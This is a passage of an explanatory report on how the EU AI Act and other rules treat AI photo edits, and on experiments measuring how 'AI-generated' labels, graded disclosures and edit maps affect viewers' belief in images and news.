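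Cameras raise the same difficulty before any editing starts. Meding and Sorge (2024), writing about where legitimate processing ends under the AI Act, describe Samsung phones that automatically replace the moon in a picture with an improved version. The added detail may well be accurate, since nearly the same side of the moon always faces Earth. In a photo of an evening on the beach, it misleads nobody about the evening, but it would mislead someone using the photo to compare phone cameras or look for a fresh meteor impact.

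Their other example is Google's Best Take, which swaps faces in group photos. Each face is real, and the shots are usually only seconds apart. But the guidelines list "face replacement" among the changes that need a mark, and unlike object removal, it needs one whether or not it changes the photo's meaning. Taken literally, the guidelines would require a mark on a family portrait edited to remove one child's blink, while the moon photo could pass as a picture with enhanced clarity. An engineer could at least apply the rule about faces without knowing anything about the family.

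The weakness is that providers have to apply the test. Flat rules for marking, perhaps with an exemption for tools that can't generate new content, would be easier to program and to check. They would put marks on many trivial edits, but this would matter less if platforms treated the mark as information for investigators and reserved visible labels for content that could mislead.

### Exemptions in India, China and California

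India's internet rules, as amended in February 2026, come closest to the EU's approach. They exempt routine or good-faith editing, such as color adjustment, noise reduction and compression, if it doesn't materially alter the substance, context or meaning of the original. China's labeling measures, in force since September 2025, require visible labels from services that generate content or significantly change it, but have no comparable list of exempt edits. California's AI Transparency Act also lacks one. It requires large generative AI companies to put hidden disclosures in the images, video and audio their systems create, but leaves unclear how much of a photograph a system must change to have created the result.

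### How the rules treat the eight edits

The table assumes that a European newspaper publishes the courthouse photograph as news. The marking column applies to the company that made the editing tool, and the labeling column to the newspaper.

| Edit | Must the toolmaker mark it? | Must the newspaper label it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Brightness and white balance | No, unless the change is extreme and alters the meaning | No, with the same exception |
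| 2. AI noise reduction | No, if meaning and substance stay the same | Probably not |
| 3. AI upscaling | Apparently not, unless invented detail changes the meaning | Only if invented detail could mislead |
| 4. Blurring a bystander's face | No | Probably not |
| 5. Extending the frame | No | Unclear |
| 6. Removing the litter bin | Only if it changes meaning and substance | Unclear |
| 7. Adding tears | Yes, if AI made them | Yes, if AI made them |
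| 8. Generating a similar scene | Yes | Yes |

Extending a picture's frame could produce the mismatch that worried the retailers, where an edit is exempt from marking but still makes the picture a deep fake. A picture needs no hidden mark if software only fills in pixels to fit a vertical layout. But an extension that adds a large stretch of invented street to a news photograph might count as substantial editing of the background, and the newspaper would then have to label a picture that its software had left unmarked. The same extension in an advertisement for the lawyers' firm would probably need neither a mark nor a label.

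Article 50 covers only AI, so tears painted onto an image by hand need no mark or label, even if they deceive many people. But the EU's Digital Services Act lists prominent marking of realistic false images among the measures that very large platforms can take against systemic risks, whether or not the images were made with AI.

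## What viewers infer from an "AI-generated" label

Photographers objected to the "Made with AI" label because they thought viewers would assume that AI had made the whole picture. European lawmakers expect a visible label to keep people from being fooled by deep fakes. Researchers have now run enough experiments to check parts of both predictions.

Most of the experiments use a *binary label*, which either tells viewers that AI was involved or doesn't appear at all. Suppose an editor uses generative fill to remove the litter bin from the courthouse photograph, and a platform labels the photograph "AI-generated". Some viewers might take the label to mean "false" and conclude that no officers led the woman out. Others might take it to mean "wholly synthetic" and conclude that no photographer was there. People who get used to such labels might also assume that a picture without one is authentic.

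These mistakes can occur separately. People who see a courtroom sketch know that nobody photographed the scene, but still believe the trial took place.

### Labels on misleading pictures

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments from late 2023 in which 7,579 Americans each saw one social media post. Every post contained an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had flagged as misleading. Some participants saw the post without a label, and the rest saw it with one of several labels. After a short distracting task, all participants rated how much they believed the post's claim.

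The researchers compared *process labels*, which describe how the content was made, with *harm labels*, which warn that it may mislead. In the first experiment (3,223 people and 14 posts), the process label "AI-Generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval, 0.03 to 0.24). That drop would move someone from the middle of the unlabeled group to about its 44th percentile. "Manipulated" lowered belief by 0.27 standard deviations and "False" by 0.23.

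In the second experiment (4,356 people and 29 posts), the researchers varied the two kinds of information independently. Telling people that AI had generated the image lowered belief by 0.18 standard deviations on average, and warning them that it could mislead lowered belief by 0.14. Participants rated "AI-Generated" as more helpful than "Misleading" for judging whether the content was true, although only "Misleading" concerns truth. "AI-Generated" had no clear effect on whether people said they would share or like the post.

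These results look encouraging for labels, but the experiment could not have detected harm to honest pictures because every post in it was misleading. Any drop in belief counted as an improvement, so a label that made people distrust everything would have scored best. The same label might also make people doubt an accurate news story with an AI illustration, but the experiment included no such story. Wittenberg and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that platforms often label all the AI images they detect, misleading or not.

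### When the claim is true

For *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2026), Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues showed 24 posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the EU in April 2025. Twelve posts made true claims and twelve made false ones. In each group, six posts had AI-generated images and six had images made by people. One of the true claims with an AI-generated image was that Lady Gaga would appear in the second season of *Wednesday*. Participants answered yes or no to whether they believed each claim.

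One group saw no labels. A second group saw an "AI-Generated" label on every AI image and on nothing else. For a third group, the researchers mislabeled two of the six posts in each category, since real labeling systems make mistakes.

The labels slightly helped people reject false claims with AI images, which they did 84.9 percent of the time with a label and 82.1 percent without one. But people in the label groups were also less likely to believe true claims with AI images (p < 0.001) and more likely to believe false claims with human-made images (p = 0.002). For a typical person and post, the coefficients in the researchers' statistical model imply that belief in those true claims fell by roughly 5 percentage points, from about 45 percent to 40, and belief in the false claims with human-made images rose by roughly 3 points.

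If both kinds of mistake matter equally, labeling posts that contain AI images would improve people's judgments on balance only when false claims outnumber true ones by about two to one. That may well be true of realistic AI pictures of breaking news, but it seems much less likely across all the pictures a platform labels because their metadata mentions AI.

The researchers also calculated *sensitivity*, which measures how well people distinguish true claims from false ones, regardless of how readily they believe things in general. The formula is

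d′ = z(H) − z(FA),

where H is the share of true claims a person believes, FA is the share of false claims the person believes, and z converts each share into a position on a normal curve. Someone who believed 41 percent of true claims and 24 percent of false ones would score 0.47, the average in the group without labels. With labels the average was 0.41. A change from 41 and 24 percent to 40 and 25 percent would lower the score by almost that much. The drop is therefore tiny, and with a p-value of 0.046 it could easily be chance. Still, there is no sign that labels made people better at the task overall.

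The instructions may have made people rely on the labels more than they normally would. The researchers asked participants to identify posts with false claims and, in two of the groups, explained that the platform labeled images that AI might have generated. People given that task will probably use any clue they can get, whereas someone scrolling through Instagram usually isn't trying to judge whether each post is true. The researchers also had to write the true captions for AI images themselves, because they could not find enough real examples.

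*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports similar results from two larger experiments, in which 11,044 people evaluated political news posts. Labels on AI images reduced people's belief in the posts and their willingness to share them, even when the claims were true.

*It Works When It Works* (Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong, 2025) found a different result with political images. The labels made people think humans had been less involved in creating an image, whether or not AI had generated it, but did not affect whether people thought the image was truthful.

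The studies' results may differ partly because they asked different questions. Sanderson and colleagues measured beliefs about an image's origin and its truthfulness separately. If a survey asks only whether a claim is true, people who have just learned that AI made the picture can express doubts about the picture only through their answer about the claim. Some may have meant only that the picture was not a photograph. The studies also used different images and claims, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

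### How far "AI-generated" is from "false"

Experiments with text suggest that people treat the label as a reason for mild doubt. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) compared "AI-generated" with "False" in a 2023 experiment with 1,976 Americans, each of whom saw 16 headlines. The AI label lowered ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by 2.66 percentage points, while labeling false headlines as false lowered them by 9.33 points. The AI label had about the same effect on true and false headlines, and it also lowered ratings of headlines written by humans.

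This penalty doesn't seem to be limited to people who take surveys for money. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025), a random sample of 3,861 British adults read an article about universal basic income on a page that looked like BBC News. A note saying that ChatGPT had generated the article lowered its perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or about 4 percent of the scale's range, but had no significant effect on support for the policy.

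But not every text study finds a penalty. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed people policy arguments that were attributed to an expert AI model, attributed to a human expert or left unattributed. Of those who saw a label, 94.6 percent believed it, yet it made no significant difference to how accurate or persuasive they found the message. One likely reason is that people can judge an argument on its merits whoever wrote it. A news report is harder to judge this way because readers have to trust that somebody checked the facts, and a photograph is harder still because its value as evidence depends on a camera having recorded the scene.

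The Debrief describes a study of science posts in which the AI label sometimes made misinformation more credible and correct information less credible. The drop for correct information matches the other experiments, but the rise for misinformation is the opposite of what Höltervennhoff and colleagues found. Readers may expect different things from an AI's account of a scientific finding than from an AI's picture of a riot.

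There is fairly good evidence that an AI label makes people doubt some true claims. The evidence that people read the label as "false" is weaker, because its effects are small and the word "False" had a much larger effect on headlines. The question is more open for pictures. In the first experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues, "False" lowered belief somewhat more than "AI-Generated" did, but the difference was not statistically significant.

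### A label on a news outlet's picture

A newspaper that labels an AI picture might also worry about its reputation. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 British adults the same article from The Conversation about protests in California. Some saw the original news agency photograph, with or without its credit. Others saw a closely matched picture from OpenAI's image generator DALL·E, with or without a label. The researchers then asked participants whether they wanted the outlet's weekly newsletter.

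| Picture | Wanted the newsletter | Later said the picture was AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Real photograph, no credit | 36.5% | 47.2% |
| Real photograph, with credit | 39.3% | 42.9% |
| AI picture, no label | 37.0% | 45.8% |
| AI picture, labeled | 37.2% | 51.6% |

Neither the AI picture nor the label had a detectable effect on demand for the newsletter. The experiment could rule out average effects larger than about 5.5 to 7.8 percentage points, but not a loss of two or three points, which might still matter to a publisher. Readers rated the outlet's quality slightly lower when they saw the labeled AI picture than when they saw the credited photograph.

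The label may have had so little effect because many readers didn't notice or remember it. As the last column shows, only about half of the people who saw the labeled AI picture said afterwards that it was AI-generated, although they had spent more than 90 seconds on the page on average. Nearly as many said the same of the real photograph. The question had no "unsure" option, so many of these answers were probably guesses.

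People who thought the picture was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter, even when the photograph was real. Adena and colleagues conclude that this belief reduced demand. But people who already distrusted the outlet may also have been more likely to suspect that its picture was AI-generated, and the researchers asked about the picture only after people had decided about the newsletter. When the researchers used the random assignment of labels to isolate the effect of the belief, they found that it lowered ratings of the outlet but had no clear effect on demand.

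They also report that AI pictures increase demand when readers don't recognize them as AI-generated. Their comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because it sets readers who mistook an AI picture for a photograph against readers who mistook a photograph for an AI picture. These groups differed in both what they believed and what they saw. Among people with the same belief, the picture's actual source made no systematic difference.

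### Reading the label as "all of it"

The label was explicitly about the image, but a few readers in that experiment thought it covered more. One wrote, "I assume the whole article, not just the photo, is AI generated."

The best evidence for this kind of misreading comes from Altay and Gilardi's second experiment, in March 2024, with 3,003 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw headlines labeled as AI-generated without any explanation. Others first read one of these definitions:

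- a journalist chose the topic and wrote the article, and AI improved its clarity and style;
- a journalist chose the topic, and AI wrote a first draft from the journalist's sources;
- AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article.

When the label was not defined, it lowered ratings by 0.10 points on six-point scales (95 percent confidence interval 0.03 to 0.18). It lowered them by 0.08 points when people had read that AI did everything, and had no detectable effect with either of the other definitions. Altay and Gilardi infer that people who see an unexplained label assume full automation.

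This inference is reasonable but indirect, because the two milder definitions both mention a journalist, which might reassure readers whatever they had assumed before. When the researchers asked people what "AI-generated" meant, participants agreed most strongly that AI wrote the whole article (an average of 5.11 out of 7). But they also tended to agree that the term covered lesser uses, such as writing a first draft or summarizing an article to create a headline (4.77). Many people seem to understand that the term is vague but still react as if it had its strongest meaning.

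There is less evidence about pictures than about text. Sanderson and colleagues found that people see less human involvement in an image when it is labeled, even if AI did not generate it. This shows that people believe the label, but not whether they imagine a retouched photograph or a scene made from a prompt. Matt Suess's worry that Instagram users would take his sunrise picture for "a prompt" is therefore plausible and consistent with how readers respond to labeled text, but none of these experiments tested it.

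### What a missing label suggests

The remaining mistake is to trust unlabeled pictures more because other pictures have labels. Researchers call this the *implied authenticity effect*. The idea comes from research on fact-checking. In 2020, Pennycook and colleagues found that warnings on some false headlines made people slightly more likely to believe the headlines without warnings.

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, looked for the same effect with pictures. In April 2025 they showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, mostly about politics. Six contained real news photographs, and six contained generated or altered pictures. One group saw no labels. The other two groups saw either an "AI-generated" or a "Misleading" label on three of the six fakes, chosen at random for each person. Participants rated whether the event in each picture had happened, on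 a scale converted to run from 0 (definitely not) to 1 (definitely).

The "AI-generated" label lowered ratings of pictures by 0.091 and the "Misleading" label lowered them by 0.093, each just under 0.3 standard deviations. The smaller text under "Misleading" also told people that the post contained AI-generated media, so the experiment compared an AI label with an AI label plus a warning. The results therefore don't show that a process label works as well as a harm label. Wittenberg and colleagues separated the two kinds of label and are a better source for that comparison.

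Seeing labels on some pictures raised viewers' ratings of unlabeled ones by 0.019 (confidence interval 0.006 to 0.031), about a fifth of the direct effect. Whether this does harm depends on which pictures were rated higher. Ratings of real photographs rose by a statistically significant 0.024, which is a good outcome because it means viewers trusted them a little more. The increase for unlabeled fakes was 0.011 and not statistically significant. Pawelczyk and colleagues caution that their sample was too small to establish that the two increases differ.

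If a label lowers belief in a fake by 0.091 and belief in each unlabeled fake rises by 0.019, about five unlabeled fakes would cancel the benefit of one labeled fake. With the lower figure of 0.011, it would take about eight. In the August 2026 sample, platforms missed about two deepfakes for each one they labeled. By this rough calculation, labels still reduce belief in fakes overall, assuming that people in a real feed react as they did in the survey.

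That calculation leaves out real photographs with false captions. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that people were more likely to believe false claims paired with human-made images when other posts had AI labels. This is the most worrying result about missing labels because better detection would not fix it. Even a perfect labeling system would leave a real photograph unlabeled, and the false caption would benefit from the missing label. The researchers suggest that people may assume the platform has checked everything, or may be so focused on spotting AI that they overlook older forms of deception.

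Belief in true claims with human-made images did not rise in that experiment, though one would expect a rise if people took a missing label as a sign of authenticity. Mislabeling may have hidden a small increase, since half of the people in the label groups saw some real photographs with an AI label.

In other studies, Altay and Gilardi found no spillover for headlines, and Sanderson and colleagues found a total effect close to zero for images. These results conflict less with those of Pawelczyk and colleagues than they seem to. In Altay and Gilardi's second experiment, the confidence interval for unlabeled headlines, converted to Pawelczyk's scale, runs from about −0.008 to 0.022. That range includes Pawelczyk's 0.019, an effect small enough to miss easily. Sanderson and colleagues studied unlabeled synthetic images, for which Pawelczyk and colleagues found no clear increase either.

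The effect of a missing label may also differ between text and pictures. In 2023 and early 2024, most readers probably assumed a person had written any headline, so they learned nothing new from a missing label. By 2025, nearly half of the British readers in the newsletter experiment thought a genuine news photograph was AI-generated. When people are that suspicious, a missing label can do more to reassure them.

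Labels can also increase suspicion. Sanderson and colleagues report that their near-zero result combines two opposing effects. Labels made unlabeled images seem more authentic, but they also made people more skeptical in general. Höltervennhoff and colleagues saw signs of the same skepticism. In the group whose labels were all correct, 67.3 percent said they had noticed unlabeled AI images, although there weren't any. The balance between reassurance and suspicion may change as people learn how reliable a platform's labels are, which a ten-minute survey can't measure.

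The implied authenticity effect probably exists for pictures, but it is small, and the evidence that it makes people trust unlabeled AI fakes is still weak.

### Lightly edited photographs

The dispute over the "Made with AI" label was about real photographs with small edits, such as the removal of a speck of dust. None of the picture experiments described in detail here included such a photograph. Wittenberg and colleagues used misleading AI-generated images, Höltervennhoff and colleagues divided their pictures into AI-generated and human-made, and Adena and colleagues compared a real photograph with a fully AI-generated copy.

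One picture in Pawelczyk's experiment comes closest to being an exception. It showed the activist Greta Thunberg holding a sign with an obscene slogan against Israel. The photograph was real, but somebody had replaced the sign's original words, "Free Palestine". The table compares the picture's average ratings with those of the other five fakes.

| Picture | No label | "AI-generated" | "Misleading" |
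|---|---|---|---|
| Thunberg's sign | 0.350 | 0.217 | 0.244 |
| Mike Tyson with a Palestinian flag | 0.389 | 0.255 | 0.248 |
| Julian Assange | 0.382 | 0.254 | 0.256 |
| Dinner with Putin and Trump | 0.207 | 0.117 | 0.129 |
| Green Party congress | 0.193 | 0.137 | 0.110 |
| British police and imams | 0.108 | 0.088 | 0.070 |

The "AI-generated" label lowered the rating of the Thunberg picture by 0.133 and of the Tyson picture by 0.134, so viewers apparently doubted the altered Thunberg photograph as much as the fabricated Tyson one. But viewers were asked whether the event in the picture had taken place. A low rating could therefore mean they believed that Thunberg never held up that slogan, which is correct, or that she never held up a sign at all, which is wrong. The researchers point out that "AI-generated" may be misleading for this picture, since somebody could have changed the words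 with ordinary photo editing.

This was also not a light edit in the sense that matters to photographers. It changed a small part of the frame but reversed much of what the picture conveyed, like the tears in the courthouse photograph. Viewers were right to believe the picture less, though they would be wrong to believe a photograph any less because a speck had been removed.

Before their survey, Höltervennhoff and colleagues asked 18 people in five focus groups about partial edits. A few participants thought minor edits such as filters needed no label, because people had used filters for years without one. Others wanted a label on every AI edit, since it is hard to tell when a subtle change affects the meaning. Some suggested separate labels such as "edited with AI", and one worried that this would make the system too complicated. These are opinions about what platforms should do, and people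 can hold them without knowing how a label would affect their own judgment.

The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could take a real news photograph of officers leading a woman out of a courthouse and make three versions, one with a speck removed, one with a litter bin removed and one with tears added to her face. They would show each version with and without an "AI-generated" label, and ask viewers separately whether AI had made the whole picture, whether officers had led the woman out of the courthouse, and whether she had been crying. The photographers' complaint would be right if labeling the version with only a speck removed made viewers doubt that officers had led her out. If the label changed only what viewers believed about the editing, such a blunt label would be less harmful than the photographers fear.

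## How viewers read graded disclosures

The label "AI-generated" may make a lightly retouched photograph sound wholly synthetic, so a platform could instead use a *graded disclosure*, which distinguishes kinds or amounts of AI involvement. The platform might put "AI-edited" on a photograph with a speck of dust removed and "AI-generated" on a scene made from a prompt, or list the edits and outline the changed areas. This only helps if viewers notice the difference and draw roughly the right conclusion from it.

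### What the words suggest

In 2023, Epstein, Fang, Arechar and Rand tested nine possible terms on more than 5,100 people in the United States, Mexico, Brazil, India and China. Eastwood explains in *How should AI-generated content be labeled?* that each person received one term, read descriptions of 20 types of content, and decided which types it applied to.

People associated "AI generated", "generated with an AI tool" and "AI manipulated" most closely with content made using AI. They associated "manipulated" and "deepfake" most closely with misleading content, whether or not AI had made it. They did not associate "edited" closely with either.

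"AI manipulated" therefore seems a poor label for warning people about a doctored photograph. "Manipulated" suggests deception on its own, but people apparently paid more attention to the "AI" in front of it. "AI-edited" and the EU's "AI modified" could have the same problem, though neither was among the nine terms.

Eastwood does not report whether people used the terms to distinguish edited photographs from generated scenes. Their task was also easier than a viewer's, because they could read how each item was made. A viewer who sees only the label "AI manipulated" has to guess whether somebody removed a speck or added tears.

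Label wording may also need testing in each language. Chinese speakers associated "artificial" with human involvement, whereas the word suggests automation in English, Portuguese and Spanish.

### Two labels on the same picture

The most useful experiment would show everyone the same picture, labeled "AI-edited" for some viewers and "AI-generated" for others. No published experiment seems to have done this.

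*AI-Generated or AI-Modified?* (Jung, Hua and colleagues, 2025) reports on a focus group of 14 people, not an experiment. Some participants assumed that anything with an AI label was fake, while others thought it looked trendy or took it for an advertisement. *AI Disclosure Semantics in Visual Design* (Medina Galán) draws on interviews with photographers, digital artists and other creators about the labels "AI-Generated", "AI-Assisted", "Co-created" and "Made with AI". The creators worried that vague wording would hide the human ideas behind their work, but the interviews don't show how audiences interpret the labels.

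### Adding detail to a label

Researchers have done more work on how much information a label should contain. *Labeling Synthetic Content* (Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues, 2025) compared ten label designs in an online experiment with 911 people. The designs varied in tone, icon and color, position, and level of detail. Each person saw eight social media images, four of them real. The images had either no labels or the same label design throughout, apparently even on the real ones.

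Every design made people more inclined to believe that AI had created or significantly altered the images. Two "Made with AI" designs had the strongest effect, with average ratings of about 3.5 on a five-point scale. But the choice of design explained less than 1 percent of the variation in people's answers. The question also combined "created" with "significantly altered", so it is unclear which one people had in mind.

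People put the most trust in a detailed label modeled on Content Credentials, rating it 3.44 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.00 to 3.35 for the other designs. Only 62 people saw it, and its tone and position also differed from those of some other designs, so the extra detail may not explain its small lead. Trust is also a doubtful measure of success if half the labels were on real photographs.

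Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions*, concentrated on detail. They showed 105 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, six AI-generated images with labels at three levels:

- the basic label said only "AI-generated";
- the moderate label also described the image and named the model;
- the maximum label added a warning that the image might not accurately represent real events.

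Each participant saw two images at each level, plus two unlabeled real photographs. Three of the AI images were low-stakes (mountains, animals and a portrait) and three were high-stakes (a protest, police and robot troops).

Participants preferred the longest label. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.70 points clearer and 1.15 points more informative than the basic one. But the label's level of detail had no significant effect on how believable or manipulated the images seemed, or on whether people wanted to like, share or comment on them.

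The stakes made more difference. Participants rated the low-stakes images 0.45 points more believable than the high-stakes ones, and were more inclined to look for further information about the high-stakes ones. This may have had as much to do with the particular images as with their stakes, since an image of a mountain is more believable than one of a troop of robots.

Unsurprisingly, more detail left belief unchanged. Every AI image in the experiment was fully generated, and all three labels disclosed that. Learning a model's name gives a viewer little reason to change their mind about a protest. When the researchers asked what people wanted from labels, 24 percent mentioned whether AI had made all or only part of an image, but none of the three labels distinguished these cases.

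Other research suggests that some details do affect judgments. Chen and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Feng, Parsons and others found that detailed provenance information lowered trust, particularly in potentially deceptive media. Ideally, an edit history would have this effect. The stated reason for using AI can matter too. According to LeeYouk and Karahalios, Li and Lu found that people responded better to generated news images when the outlet said it had used AI to protect someone's privacy than when it said it had done so to save money. But a stated purpose is much harder to check than whether someone used a generative tool.

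### Disclosures in news articles

The study that came closest to testing "edited" against "generated" used text. For *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), Prajod, Cools and colleagues recruited 40 people around a research institute to read short political and lifestyle articles. Some were published stories with small changes by ChatGPT, and others were new versions that ChatGPT had written based on a published story.

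All participants first read articles without disclosures. One group then read articles with one-line disclosures, and the other read articles with detailed ones. The one-line disclosures said either that an AI tool had added "an extra layer to the editing process" or that it had largely generated the article. The detailed ones listed the tasks AI had performed, said that people had reviewed the article, and gave an address for reporting errors.

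After each article, participants rated its fairness, accuracy and lack of bias, which added up to a trust score between 3 and 15. They could also spend a token to see the original source. At the end of each session, they decided whether they would subscribe to the fictional outlet.

| Measure | No disclosure | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in political articles | 10.57 | 10.70 | 10.69 |
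| Trust in lifestyle articles | 9.94 | 10.16 | 9.18 |
| Sources checked, per 100 articles | 31 | 42 | 46 |
| Would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

In interviews afterwards, 22 of the 34 people included in the analysis preferred the detailed disclosure and 11 preferred one line. Yet detailed disclosures lowered trust in the lifestyle articles, and fewer of the people who read these disclosures wanted to subscribe. Both results can be true because people may be glad to know that AI wrote most of an article and, for that reason, decide not to pay for it.

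The evidence that readers distinguished light editing from generation is weak. The two kinds of article received similar trust scores. Readers subscribed less often when AI had done most of the writing, but the percentages imply a difference of only two people in each group. Both the articles and the disclosures differed, so even a larger gap would have been hard to interpret. Detailed disclosures also contained several kinds of information, and the error-reporting address might have made some readers think about errors.

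The researchers excluded six participants, 15 percent of the total, who said they had not noticed or read at least one disclosure despite being told to read the disclosures first. Many more people will presumably miss a notice while scrolling. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) found in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* that labels on faces changed how 30 people's eyes moved but did not increase their total viewing time. If longer notices don't increase viewing time either, people who read them will spend less time looking at the picture.

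*Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (2026) argues that detailed disclosures could become dark patterns (designs that mislead users) if readers scroll past them and assume that an outlet with such a long notice must be open about its methods. But it warns that a one-line notice leaves readers searching the text for signs of AI.

A popular compromise is to show a short notice, with more detail for anyone who wants it. Fifteen participants in the newsroom study suggested something similar. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026) reports the same number, but it seems to describe the same interviews and so adds no independent support. Sekwenz notes that the EU's Code of Practice also proposes a second layer of information about what AI manipulated.

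People may ask for a detailed edit history but not open it, since very few Instagram users tap the "AI info" label. A useful edit history might get more taps than the generic explanation behind that label, but it would need far more to reach most viewers.

### Showing where AI changed a picture

*Unspectacular Feed*, the prototype by LeeYouk and Karahalios, makes the details harder to miss. When creators upload an image, they choose from a list of AI techniques and can add the purpose, the model, a summary of the prompt and the source image. They can also draw around the altered areas. Viewers can open this record or switch to a mode that blurs those areas and displays the creator's explanation over them. For the courthouse photograph with added tears, a blurred patch over the woman's face would show viewers which part was altered.

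The researchers tested the system with 15 creators and 15 viewers, using images related to the conflict between the United States and Iran. The creators played the editor of an online magazine and uploaded three images that fictional reporters had sent them, along with notes on how AI had been used.

Even with these notes, they disagreed about what to disclose. For a fully generated picture of an airstrike, nine chose "scene simulation", two "scene extension", two "visual enhancement", one "public-figure simulation", and one "audio cleanup", which does not apply to a silent picture. Only six marked nearly the whole image as altered; three marked part of it and six marked nothing. People labeling their own pictures might have done better, but they would also have had more reason to choose a flattering description.

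Viewers looked at nine posts, three each with generated, partly altered and original images. In a later survey, they gave a generated example an average credibility of 1.53 out of 5, a partly altered one 2.33 and an original 4.27. We would expect this order if viewers understood the disclosures, but the examples showed different scenes, and some may simply have looked more plausible.

In their comments, one viewer was surprised to learn from an altered picture of graves that AI could change details in a real photograph. Another trusted the picture less because the editing seemed unnecessary. Viewers also judged the disclosure separately from the picture. In 26 of 135 ratings, they were comfortable with the disclosure but had little trust in what the image showed. That is a good result, because honestly disclosing that an image of an airstrike is fabricated should not make viewers believe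 the airstrike happened.

A study of 15 viewers can expose problems, such as a menu that people misread, but it can't measure how common they are. Twelve of the viewers said they understood how AI had been used. Even if all 15 had been a random sample of social media users, the true share could plausibly have been anywhere from about 52 to 96 percent. The study also had no group with ordinary binary labels, so it can't show that the system works better than "AI info." Because the instructions prompted viewers to open the records, we also can't tell whether people would use the system without being prompted.

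Sahni, Dierk and colleagues (2026), in *Who Shaped What?*, tested a different kind of map. Their prototype from Adobe and Columbia University, called Roop, suggests AI edits to parts of a picture and records how the user responds. It then colors each area by how much the user negotiated over it. The score for an area is

c = T + V + M + R + A,

where T is the number of chat messages, V the number of suggestions previewed and M the number of requests for similar ones. R is 1 if the user rejected a suggestion, and A is 1 if the user applied one.

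The colors depend on how the areas rank within one editing session. Suppose a user edits only the sky and the pavement. If the sky scores 6 and the pavement 5, the sky gets the warmest color and the pavement the coolest, although the user did almost the same amount of work on each. When users paint over an area and type their own instruction, Roop automatically gives that area the warmest color.

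Twenty people edited pictures with Roop, marked which decisions they considered their own, and then compared their marks with the map. Eleven distinguished asking for a change from deciding how it looked. One, for example, wanted zombies but left the choice of zombie to the AI. Another argued with the system at length about a road, gave up, and considered the road mainly the AI's work because the effort had not given them control over the result.

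Sahni and colleagues present the map as a way to start such conversations, not as a measure of who contributed what. They recruited people to reflect on their own edits and did not test how other viewers would read the map. The map would mislead readers about whether a news photograph is accurate. If someone painted over the woman's face and typed "add tears", the map would show her face in the color for the most human involvement, but a reader needs to know that the tears are false, whoever thought of them. Roop can also blend the separate edits by changing light and contrast across the whole picture, which the map does not record.

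### What a second label gains and loses

An example with invented numbers helps show what viewers could learn from a second label. Suppose a platform labels 1,000 posts that involve AI. Of these, 700 are edited photographs, 35 of them deceptive, and 300 are fully generated pictures, 90 of them deceptive. Real proportions could be quite different.

| Labeling system | Posts | Deceptive posts | Chance of deception |
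|---|---|---|---|
| One label for everything | 1,000 | 125 | 12.5% |
| Two labels: "AI-edited" | 700 | 35 | 5% |
| Two labels: "AI-generated" | 300 | 90 | 30% |

With a single label, viewers who know the overall rate of deception will be too suspicious of edited photographs and not suspicious enough of generated pictures. Separate labels for the two correct both errors. They also help anyone with limited time to check posts. A fact-checker who examines 300 posts at random under the single label would expect to find 37 or 38 deceptive ones, but with separate labels could find 90 by examining everything labeled "AI-generated".

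The drawback is that 35 of the 125 deceptive posts, or 28 percent, now have the milder label. The random check would have found 10 or 11 of them, while the targeted one finds none. These posts could also do disproportionate damage, since they might include doctored news photographs like the White House's picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong.

Viewers who notice only the letters "AI" are no worse off with two labels than with one. The danger comes from making the milder label less visible, as Meta did when it moved disclosures for edited content into a menu. Most people would then see no label on the 35 deceptive edits, and some might take that as a sign of authenticity.

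Under-disclosure is a more serious problem, because a milder label gives people a reason to lie. Suppose the people who posted 45 of the 90 deceptive generated pictures claim that they only edited a photograph. The "AI-edited" group would grow to 745 posts, 80 of them deceptive, raising its rate of deception from 5 to about 11 percent. The "AI-generated" group would shrink to 255 posts, 45 of them deceptive, lowering its rate from 30 to about 18 percent. Nearly two thirds of the deceptive posts would then have the milder label.

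Honest creators have a motive to choose the milder label too. LeeYouk and Karahalios cite 13 experiments in which Schilke and Reimann found that people trust someone less after they disclose using AI, even when disclosure is mandatory. LeeYouk and Karahalios also warn that a creator could admit to removing a small object to look candid while hiding that the whole picture was generated. Participants in the focus group by Jung and colleagues preferred labels from creators to labels from platforms, but creators' labels are the easiest to abuse in this way.

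Detection software would not easily catch such a lie. The detector in Unspectacular Feed estimates whether AI was involved, so its result for a fully generated picture would be consistent with an "AI-edited" label. It also detected only 35 percent of edited images in the researchers' tests, compared with 73 percent of generated ones. A signed record from the editing program would be better evidence when it survives, since it could show whether the work began with a photograph.

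Even honest people will disagree about borderline cases. LeeYouk and Karahalios point out that only 9 of the 40 platforms examined in *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) explicitly define AI-generated content or a related idea. TikTok avoids the problem by using one creator label for content that AI "completely generated or significantly edited".

Rijsbosch and colleagues needed firmer categories for their audit of platforms. They counted a picture as partially manipulated if AI had inserted or removed a person, however small, and as fully manipulated if AI had changed the whole scene. They also had an "unclear" category, which is reasonable for researchers but doesn't help viewers much.

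Under those definitions, adding a man to the corner of the courthouse photograph would count as partial manipulation. Turning it into a watercolor would count as full manipulation, although that deceives nobody. The sharpened frame of Alex Pretti's shooting is harder to classify because it began as real footage, which suggests "AI-edited", but the model redrew the entire frame.

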